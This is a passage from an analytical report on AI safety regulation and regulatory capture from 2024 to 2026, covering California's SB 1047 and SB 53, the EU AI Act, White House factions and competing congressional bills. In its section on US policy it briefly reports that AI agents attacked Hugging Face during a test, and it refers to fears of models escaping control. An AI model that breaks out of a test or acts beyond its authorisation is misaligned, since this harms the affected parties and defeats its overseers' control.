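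The two claims are in tension but not contradictory. A developer can revise its tests in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to correct a mistake. But a developer can revise its promises just as easily, as Anthropic's pause showed. Yew and Judge's argument is about the effects of adopting safety techniques, and they do not claim that the techniques fail or that companies adopt them insincerely. The argument would be stronger if they had identified a law that failed because of these effects.

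One of their main examples, Amodei's 2024 letter about the California bill SB 1047, is also less clear than it looks. They quote him calling the youth of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but he also told the governor in that letter that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for capture in the public comments that American agencies request before they make rules, where outsiders can see the lobbying. Companies could in theory overwhelm officials with technical material that only an expert can check, which legal scholars call information capture. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI consultations and used software to extract the sources that each one cited.

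Companies cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, but that figure is based on only 117 citations.

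Tran and colleagues conclude that companies do not seem to capture regulators through public comments alone. They may not need to, because they can meet officials privately, and a developer's unsupported statement about its own model may carry more weight than an academic's cited sources. The citation gap is still awkward for companies that demand "evidence-based" policy. Companies may also leave some of the citing to trade associations, which many of them pay to speak for them and which cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did.

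Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and about international AI summits. They found 249 instances of what they regard as capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. So in their sample, companies and governments resisted rules mostly by talking about growth, and safety was not among the leading arguments. But news articles tend to cover open conflict, so quieter uses of safety language might not appear in them.

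People who agree that capture is a danger draw opposite conclusions from it. Jacob Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI is especially prone to capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Metcalf's argument to support passing fewer new laws. He argues that companies will shape any special AI rules because agencies depend on them for expertise, so courts should rely on old, general law about fraud and harm. Birhane and colleagues want the public to treat capture as an emergency and to limit the companies' influence. Dickinson gives too little weight to the fact that general law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt, which is of little help if the harm is a catastrophe.

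### California's two bills

SB 1047 was a good test of Stigler's theory because it would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. If the largest companies wanted strict rules to keep others out, they should have welcomed the bill.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
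|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked that compliance with federal or European arrangements should count |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a step towards balanced regulation |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed it | Warned against separate rules in each state |

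Most of the companies fought the bill, including Google. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that much of the industry resisted even this narrow measure "with all their might", and contrasts this with the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the federal government in August 2024. OpenAI's position is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier statements, because Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models. Congress was not about to pass a national rule, so opposing the state bill meant in practice that there would be no rule, even if Altman could say he had always wanted a national one.

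There was a separate fight over open models. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions throughout the bill for developers who release their models openly. Some of its concerns were reasonable, since nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but that is also why an open release can be dangerous. Yew and Judge note that companies call models "open" even when they disclose little about them, so a broad exception would have rewarded companies for using the label.

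Two supporters of the bill had less obvious reasons. Musk backed it although it would have covered his own company, xAI. He had warned about AI for a decade, and the bill would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing. Anthropic supported the bill only after legislators made it milder in response to the company's requests. They dropped a proposed new state agency and barred the attorney general from suing over careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic said these changes would focus the bill on results while the science was young. Critics could reply that, because the bill dealt with catastrophes, its most valuable part was the power to act before one happened.

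Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

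SB 53 fits the congressional staffer's theory quite well. The leading developers already published frameworks, so the law mostly required them to continue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it fully covers. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. But the law also makes it harder for a developer to retreat from its framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework, but it has to publish its reasons, and the state can punish it for breaking the version in force. A company that only wanted freedom to retreat would have had some reason to oppose the law.

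### France, Mistral and the AI Act

In Europe, the start-up Mistral led the campaign against strict rules, and a government argued its case. Mistral, a Paris company founded in the spring of 2023, built general-purpose models and released some of them openly. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and early shareholders.

The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose duties on the makers of foundation models. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should instead follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, such as in medical devices, and not the underlying models. On this view, heavy duties on models would let American companies dominate the market because they could afford more lawyers.

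Mistral made this argument in the worked example, and was young enough to make it sincerely. But American companies had asked for similar things. Google told the EU in 2021 that the Act should not cover open-source software. In a white paper, OpenAI asked European regulators to interpret "high-risk" narrowly for general-purpose systems, which *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) calls a recent example of regulatory capture. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also described efforts to widen the open-source exemption and raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest duties.

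*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers a theoretical objection to regulating only the uses of AI. It models regulation as a game in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a weak standard for the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than with no regulation. This can happen because the developer moves first and can leave more of the safety work to the specialist, which is legally required to do it. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. A model of two companies cannot settle what Europe should have done, but it does show that the choice of whom to regulate can affect how safe the final product is.

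The campaign partly succeeded. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with the heaviest on those trained with the most computing power, but exempted open models from some of the lighter duties. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its new leading model without publishing the weights. Members of the European Parliament complained that an appeal to European independence had helped a large American company. The deal does not show that Microsoft was behind the campaign, since Mistral had its own need for computing power and customers. But legislators had made concessions for a champion of open, European AI, and within three months Mistral fitted that description less well.

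### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that he was afraid of what AI was becoming.

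Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had asked for such exemptions. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He repeated that he preferred a national standard to separate state laws.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, because a rule that a start-up does not have to follow costs it nothing directly. The point about customers is weaker. A start-up that builds an app on Claude is Anthropic's customer, but one that trains its own model is a potential rival, and a company can want more customers and fewer rivals. Sacks could also say that fear is hard to control once a company has spread it. Other states may copy a law without its threshold, and the cost of tracking 50 different laws falls hardest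 on small firms. But that would be an argument against careless state laws, and it would hold even if Anthropic had not planned the harm.

Sacks had financial interests in AI too. According to Hindustan Times, the Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. The firm also has a stake in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. The purchase gave Sacks an interest in a direct competitor of Anthropic, but he had accused Anthropic months earlier, so it cannot explain the accusation. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. Sacks dismissed the article and said he had followed the ethics rules. Those rules allow officials to keep some holdings, and his dislike of regulation is common among investors who have never held office. Amodei should be given the same tolerance, since he did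 not hide that he ran an AI company either.

### Amodei's essay and the share sale

Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public when *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared, and trading began less than ten weeks later. A sceptic would say that Amodei was advertising. Investors who hear that a product could take over the internet may conclude that it is very valuable, and a company with a reputation for caution may look like a safer investment after a summer of incidents.

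One of his proposals is to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The cost of this is mostly fixed, so it would burden a smaller frontier developer more than Anthropic. But start-ups that train modest models would not need these evaluators, and Anthropic accepted them before anybody else had to. Their access also puts Anthropic's trade secrets at risk, which are a large part of what investors were about to buy.

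The proposal that companies agree on limits to the pace of progress deserves more suspicion. In most industries, competitors who agree to hold back form a cartel, which antitrust law forbids. A shared limit would tend to keep companies in their current positions, with Anthropic near the front. It would also hurt Nvidia, because chips are what Stigler would call a complement to AI models, and Nvidia benefits when companies build more models. Huang's objections therefore fit his business interests, whatever he believes about safety. Amodei's third proposal, to seek agreements with authoritarian states, has no obvious commercial use for Anthropic apart from its connection with export controls.

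The same share sale is also a reason to take Amodei at his word. Chief executives about to list a company usually promise growth, but Amodei told future shareholders that the industry should move more slowly and invited governments to enforce this. If governments had agreed at once, Anthropic would have sold its shares with a legal limit on its main product. He had also been publishing similar fears long before the share sale. But he had reason to think the Trump administration would refuse, which made the invitation less risky.

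Many executives also wanted rules in 2026 because they disliked the administration's improvised oversight. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a June Politico report in which executives at frontier companies called that oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. A company can prefer a predictable rule to an official's changing decisions without wanting to crush a rival or being especially afraid of AI. This motive fits the timing of the industry's appeals at least as well as regulatory capture does.

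### A regulator paid for by the industry

Hassabis's plan for a standards body divided the AI industry in August 2026. The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American brokers must join and fund. It writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government commission. Such a body can hire experts at industry salaries and update its standards faster than Congress can pass a law.

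Hindustan Times reports that many executives supported the proposed body, but that Trump declined to set it up after Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk objected. His refusal frustrated some of his own officials in a wider struggle over AI. The three men worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would dominate the body, which is a reasonable concern about regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues list influence over private regulators among the ways companies can shape policy. The body's members could have written standards to fit Google's existing practices, or made open release so difficult that Meta had to abandon it.

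But the objection was about the body's membership and powers, which the government could have changed by giving seats to smaller developers, independent scientists and the public, or by letting officials veto the standards. The report does not show the three executives asking for either change. They said they preferred the administration's light touch, which also suited their businesses. Hassabis was no more impartial, since Google could expect a large role in the body and had much to lose from a harsher law.

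*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a single government regulator would be vulnerable to capture, even without corruption, and notes that big technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It instead proposes that private bodies, which the government would license and oversee, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

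If there are several such bodies, no one group of companies controls the rules, but a developer can choose the most lenient body. Yew and Judge point to the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis, which had a strong incentive to give good ratings because banks paid them to rate their bonds. A single body avoids this competition for customers, but it concentrates power as Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk described. Either design depends on a government that is able and willing to overrule the industry.

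### Subpoenas, a coalition and campaign money

Companies also use tactics that don't involve safety arguments. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that co-sponsored SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a subpoena for documents, including his private messages about the bill. The legislature was then in its final weeks of work on SB 53.

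OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin said that Musk was not funding Encode. Asking about Musk's money was fair in a case against him, but the demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to defend because the bill was not part of the case. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena is another fixed cost that burdens a small charity far more than a large company. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that it "doesn't seem great".

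OpenAI's role in a child-safety campaign was less visible. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had sponsored. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a compromise measure. Several other advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later put the measure on hold and sought a bill in the legislature instead.

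The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was set up to support that effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was its only funder as of April 2026. Some child-safety groups that the coalition asked for endorsements said they had not known how far OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists merely wanted the same law, whereas here a company paid for an organisation and invited the moral advocates to join it. The San Francisco Standard described the coalition's policies as vague but fairly uncontroversial, so OpenAI may have backed some useful protections. But parents' groups needed to know who was paying for the coalition to decide whether to lend it their credibility.

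The largest sums went into elections. A super PAC is an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. By early 2026 the main donations and commitments on AI were these:

| Group | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised in 2025 | A light national framework in place of state laws |
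| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

Brockman gave in his own name, not OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times, he and his wife have also given $25 million to Trump and organisations connected with him. Anthropic's opponents can fairly say that it, too, is buying influence over the people who will regulate it. Anthropic can answer that its side had far less money, and that a company that thinks a law is necessary has to help elect people who will vote for it.

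Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. An early advertisement against him attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use, and did not mention AI safety. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backed Leading the Future.

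## How have factions in the US government fought over AI safety?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier AI, and presidents had made most federal policy on it by executive order. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, and the next president can cancel it. Because these orders depend on the president's judgement, officials and executives who wanted a different policy competed to be the last to speak to him.

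### From Biden's order to "woke AI"

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any known model had needed by then, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release the model. Within days the administration also announced an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which would develop tests and try them on new models.

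Because the order dealt with discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, people who disliked one part had a reason to reject the whole. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described in 2024 how this happened. Companies had hastily added "guardrails" to stop their chatbots producing slurs and lies. When these misfired, as with Google's pictures of Black founding fathers, many on the right took the failures as proof that the technology was "woke". Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as removing such limits, arguing that AI "should not be taught to lie".

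Musk could hold that view and still fear a catastrophe, and he backed California's SB 1047 the same year. The 2024 Republican platform made no such distinction and promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending both its civil rights provisions and the duty to report on the most powerful models.

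That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But the institute had no power to censor anyone, and CAISI kept testing models under voluntary agreements, largely for national security risks, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Lutnick did the opposite of safetywashing by removing "safety" from the institute's name while keeping much of its work.

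Although his administration objected to content rules, Trump signed an order in July 2025 against "woke AI" that imposed one. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. Developers rarely want to train a separate model for one customer, so the government's conditions could also affect the chatbots everyone else uses. The administration could still say that any customer may choose what to buy.

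By September 2026, some of Trump's allies had shifted from arguing about censorship to attacking the people behind the warnings. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. In it, the adviser attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money and has long supported AI safety research. He accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and named Dario Amodei as one of its builders. Amodei says he is not a member, and Anthropic has distanced itself from the movement, although the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. It is fair to ask who paid for an idea to spread, but the answer doesn't affect whether an AI agent can break into a bank.

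### The order that Trump scrapped

By then the main dispute was inside the administration. A White House team had spent months negotiating an order that would have put new models through an extended government review. In May, David Sacks called Trump at the last minute and persuaded him to drop it, which surprised Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Wiles and Bessent urged Trump to act anyway, and on 2 June he signed a slimmer version.

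MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Wiles and Bessent got early access for the government, and Sacks got a written assurance that the framework would not become a mandatory licensing system. Hatheway notes that even the options officials were discussing in early May would not necessarily have let them block a model, so the factions were mostly arguing about how closely the government could examine models.

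The two sides feared different things. Bessent worried about the banks. Other officials studied how rogue developers or foreign states could use AI to attack local water and power utilities, and discussions widened to include biological weapons. These dangers all involve misuse, and the natural remedy is to give experts at the National Security Agency (NSA) or the CIA access to a model before criminals get it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, officials also began to fear models that nobody controlled, which is much closer to what AI safety originally meant.

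Trump thought the greater danger was that America would slow down and lose to China. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang urged him to keep regulation light. Sacks said companies were responsible for keeping control of their products, and that existing law on product liability and fraud was largely sufficient for now. This makes some sense because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But that incentive weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as a collapse of the banking system would.

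The factions also reached the president differently. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross worked through their offices. They and other officials met almost daily, and the White House held regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic. Sacks had stepped down as AI adviser in March to co-chair the president's technology council, but he and the chief executives could still phone Trump directly. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk phoned him in August to stop the industry-funded standards body. On 14 September Trump called Huang during a live taping of Sacks's podcast, and Huang put him on speaker to tell the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

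Anthropic had no such access. When its staff asked months earlier about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump, a senior official told Curi and Caputo.

Most of this account comes from unnamed sources, some of whom were clearly frustrated with Sacks. They may exaggerate his influence because it explains their own defeats. Trump's aides also had little luck convincing him that AI had serious downsides, so Sacks's phone calls may have mattered less than Trump's existing views.

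### How Mythos opened a window

The administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety policies, and was now arguing about how to write its own. The political scientist John Kingdon gave a general explanation for such reversals in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that usually develop separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists work on, and politics (including elections and the public mood). Specialists often have a solution ready long before anyone in power wants it. When an event makes a problem urgent or an election changes who is in charge, a "policy window" opens, and people with prepared proposals hurry to attach them to a problem before the window closes.

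In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos gave the Treasury and the cyber director a reason to claim a part in AI policy, which Sacks had led until then. People had been warning about AI and cyberattacks for years, but now there was a model that could carry out the attacks, and officials held round-the-clock calls about it for days. Officials could want to examine the next model without accepting any argument about superintelligence.

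OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face breach fits Kingdon's theory even better. Two days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems offered to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that drew attention to it. That mismatch would be expected if the sponsors had written most of the bill before the disclosure.

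Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day with four other members, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a draft that Trahan and Obernolte had published in June. But in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch that week.

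### Blocking models without a licensing law

The executive branch acted without waiting for Congress. On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order had disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Because anyone abroad can open a chatbot account, a company may have to withdraw a model entirely to be sure it complies with such controls. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these and other steps together amounted to a licensing regime, even if no single one did.

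That think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but its description seems accurate. Biden's order had only required companies to report on their models. Trump revoked it as a burden on innovation, but his government later stopped them.

Technical evidence seems to have had little effect on the decision about Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision came out of a "war of influence" among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline.

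The White House had already weakened CAISI. In April it removed the centre's head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. It did so partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher and which was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Britain's equivalent institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In their own reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

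Wiles and Bessent also needed such an office, though a president who wants light regulation might be expected to neglect it. Without published tests, they had to win each argument through their standing with Trump, and a company whose model the government blocked could not check the reasons.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after saying that he was the only guardrail AI needed, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though it left open later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's anger rather than a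 fine.

Its signatories included the three executives who had stopped the standards body a month earlier. They had objected that rivals might dominate that body, but when each company hires its own auditor, its rivals gain no such power. Sacks's side avoided a new law, while the officials who wanted scrutiny got outsiders into the companies.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thought this was not enough. He said in October that there was "too much profit motive" and too much of a collective action problem for self-policing to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Anthropic had used the same argument in February to explain why it no longer promised to pause alone.

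The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December the Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline makes compliance easier to check, but what the auditors may see and whether anyone has to act on a bad report matter more. Although no statute backs the deadline, developers have a practical reason to meet it, because the June export controls had shown them that the administration could hurt them in other ways.

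### Who may overrule the states?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Supporters of light regulation have wanted this for AI since at least 2025, and they first sought it without offering any federal safety rules in return. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws by itself, and Lieu's office replied that only Congress could set a national framework that would override them.

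The Trahan–Obernolte draft of June 2026 proposed safety duties for large developers in exchange for a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build models. Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, argued for one national standard instead of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The head of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, called any attempt to restrict the states unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled.

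The draft would have replaced frontier safety laws in only three states (California, New York and Illinois), far fewer than the fifty different rulebooks that would give a company a legitimate complaint. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names two other Californian laws that the draft would have overridden. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. Neither is mainly about catastrophes, so a legislator who accepted the override to get protection against bioweapons would also have given up rules about copyright and fakes.

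A federal AI law can set a floor, which lets states demand more than Congress does, or a ceiling, which does not. If the law is a ceiling, a weak federal rule can leave people with less protection than they had before. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would have let Washington stop unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws. The July version of FRONTIER barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on the same three subjects.

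Trahan changed her position after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November she published a revised plan that would keep the stronger state laws and override only the weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Unions and safety advocates had spent five months telling Trahan that the override was a mistake, and they may have persuaded her. The timing also fits the possibility that she had accepted it only to win Republican votes.

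### Populists with a safety agenda of their own

Some members of Trump's own party opposed overriding state AI laws. Chip Roy, a staunch conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Conservatives have often defended the states against the federal government, and many also dislike the big technology companies that would benefit from preemption.

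Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the leading Republican populist on AI in Congress. In 2025, months before Mythos, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to create a mandatory testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and face daily fines for releasing a model without taking part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order had used the same threshold.

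Hawley defines safety broadly. The bill's list of dangers includes loss of control and attacks by foreign adversaries, but also serious damage to civil liberties and competition, and Hawley complained that labour protections were taking "a back seat to AI". This broad definition brings in voters who fear for their jobs, though people who worry only about extinction might call it repurposing. The tests would still check for models that escape control, regardless of why those voters supported testing.

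Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, holds no office but shares the populists' hostility to the companies. On 15 September he appeared on the same programme as Bernie Sanders and Trahan at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is far more than most Republicans would accept.

The populists form a separate faction because they only partly agree with each of the other two. Like Bessent, Hawley wants the government to test models, and he told Roll Call he was glad the administration already did some of this informally. But Hawley presents the companies as a source of the danger, whereas Bessent's allies regularly consulted them while planning their guardrails. Sacks distrusts Anthropic as much as any populist does, but he thinks Washington should leave the industry alone. The populists have no known equivalent of Sacks's phone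 calls, so they depend on public pressure and their votes in Congress.

### Three bills and the power to say no

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues compared them that day and judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
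|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the model | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block it | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
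| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval required before release | No |

Who has to prove their case matters a great deal when tests leave it unclear whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under MONITOR, the company would have to wait, because it needs approval before it can release anything. Under FRONTIER, it could probably go ahead, since the government would step in only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the July version. Under SAFE, the model would have to meet the government's standards, and the Secretary could still stop it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous.

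A deadline can also shift that burden. In November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed requiring the NSA to review models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the company could release the model if the review wasn't finished by then. An understaffed agency would therefore approve models by default.

The bills' supporters also disagree about who is competent to do the testing. FRONTIER's supporters say that private specialists know more than the government and would compete to do the work well. Under the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these specialists (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Gottheimer replies that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Trahan wants the work in the Commerce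 Department and in the open, not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

SAFE comes closest to Amodei's September proposals. It would place evaluators inside the companies, though they would be government employees rather than independent evaluators. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Vance had suspected that the companies' requests for rules were a Trojan horse, but these rules would restrict Anthropic's most valuable work.

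Anthropic's own draft is much narrower. It would let the government stop a model only if the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would also need a federal judge's approval, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic and its rivals from another decision like the one in June, but it could delay action by days in an emergency.

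Rep. Sara Jacobs announced SAFE in a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Under the bill it would still do so for some time, because although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

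SAFE was also the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor in early December, and Trump can veto any of them. If every Democrat in the new Congress voted for a bill, overriding his veto would still take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even then, the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss, would hold the power to block a model. CAISI, where the White House had removed a new head after four days, would do much of the technical work under SAFE.

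## What changes when states treat AI safety as national security?

The bills before Congress in December 2026 would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous AI model. He had already blocked two models in June without such a law, by treating them as a matter of national security. Officials who rely on national security can usually act faster, and explain less, than officials who regulate an ordinary product.

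### How a danger becomes a security issue

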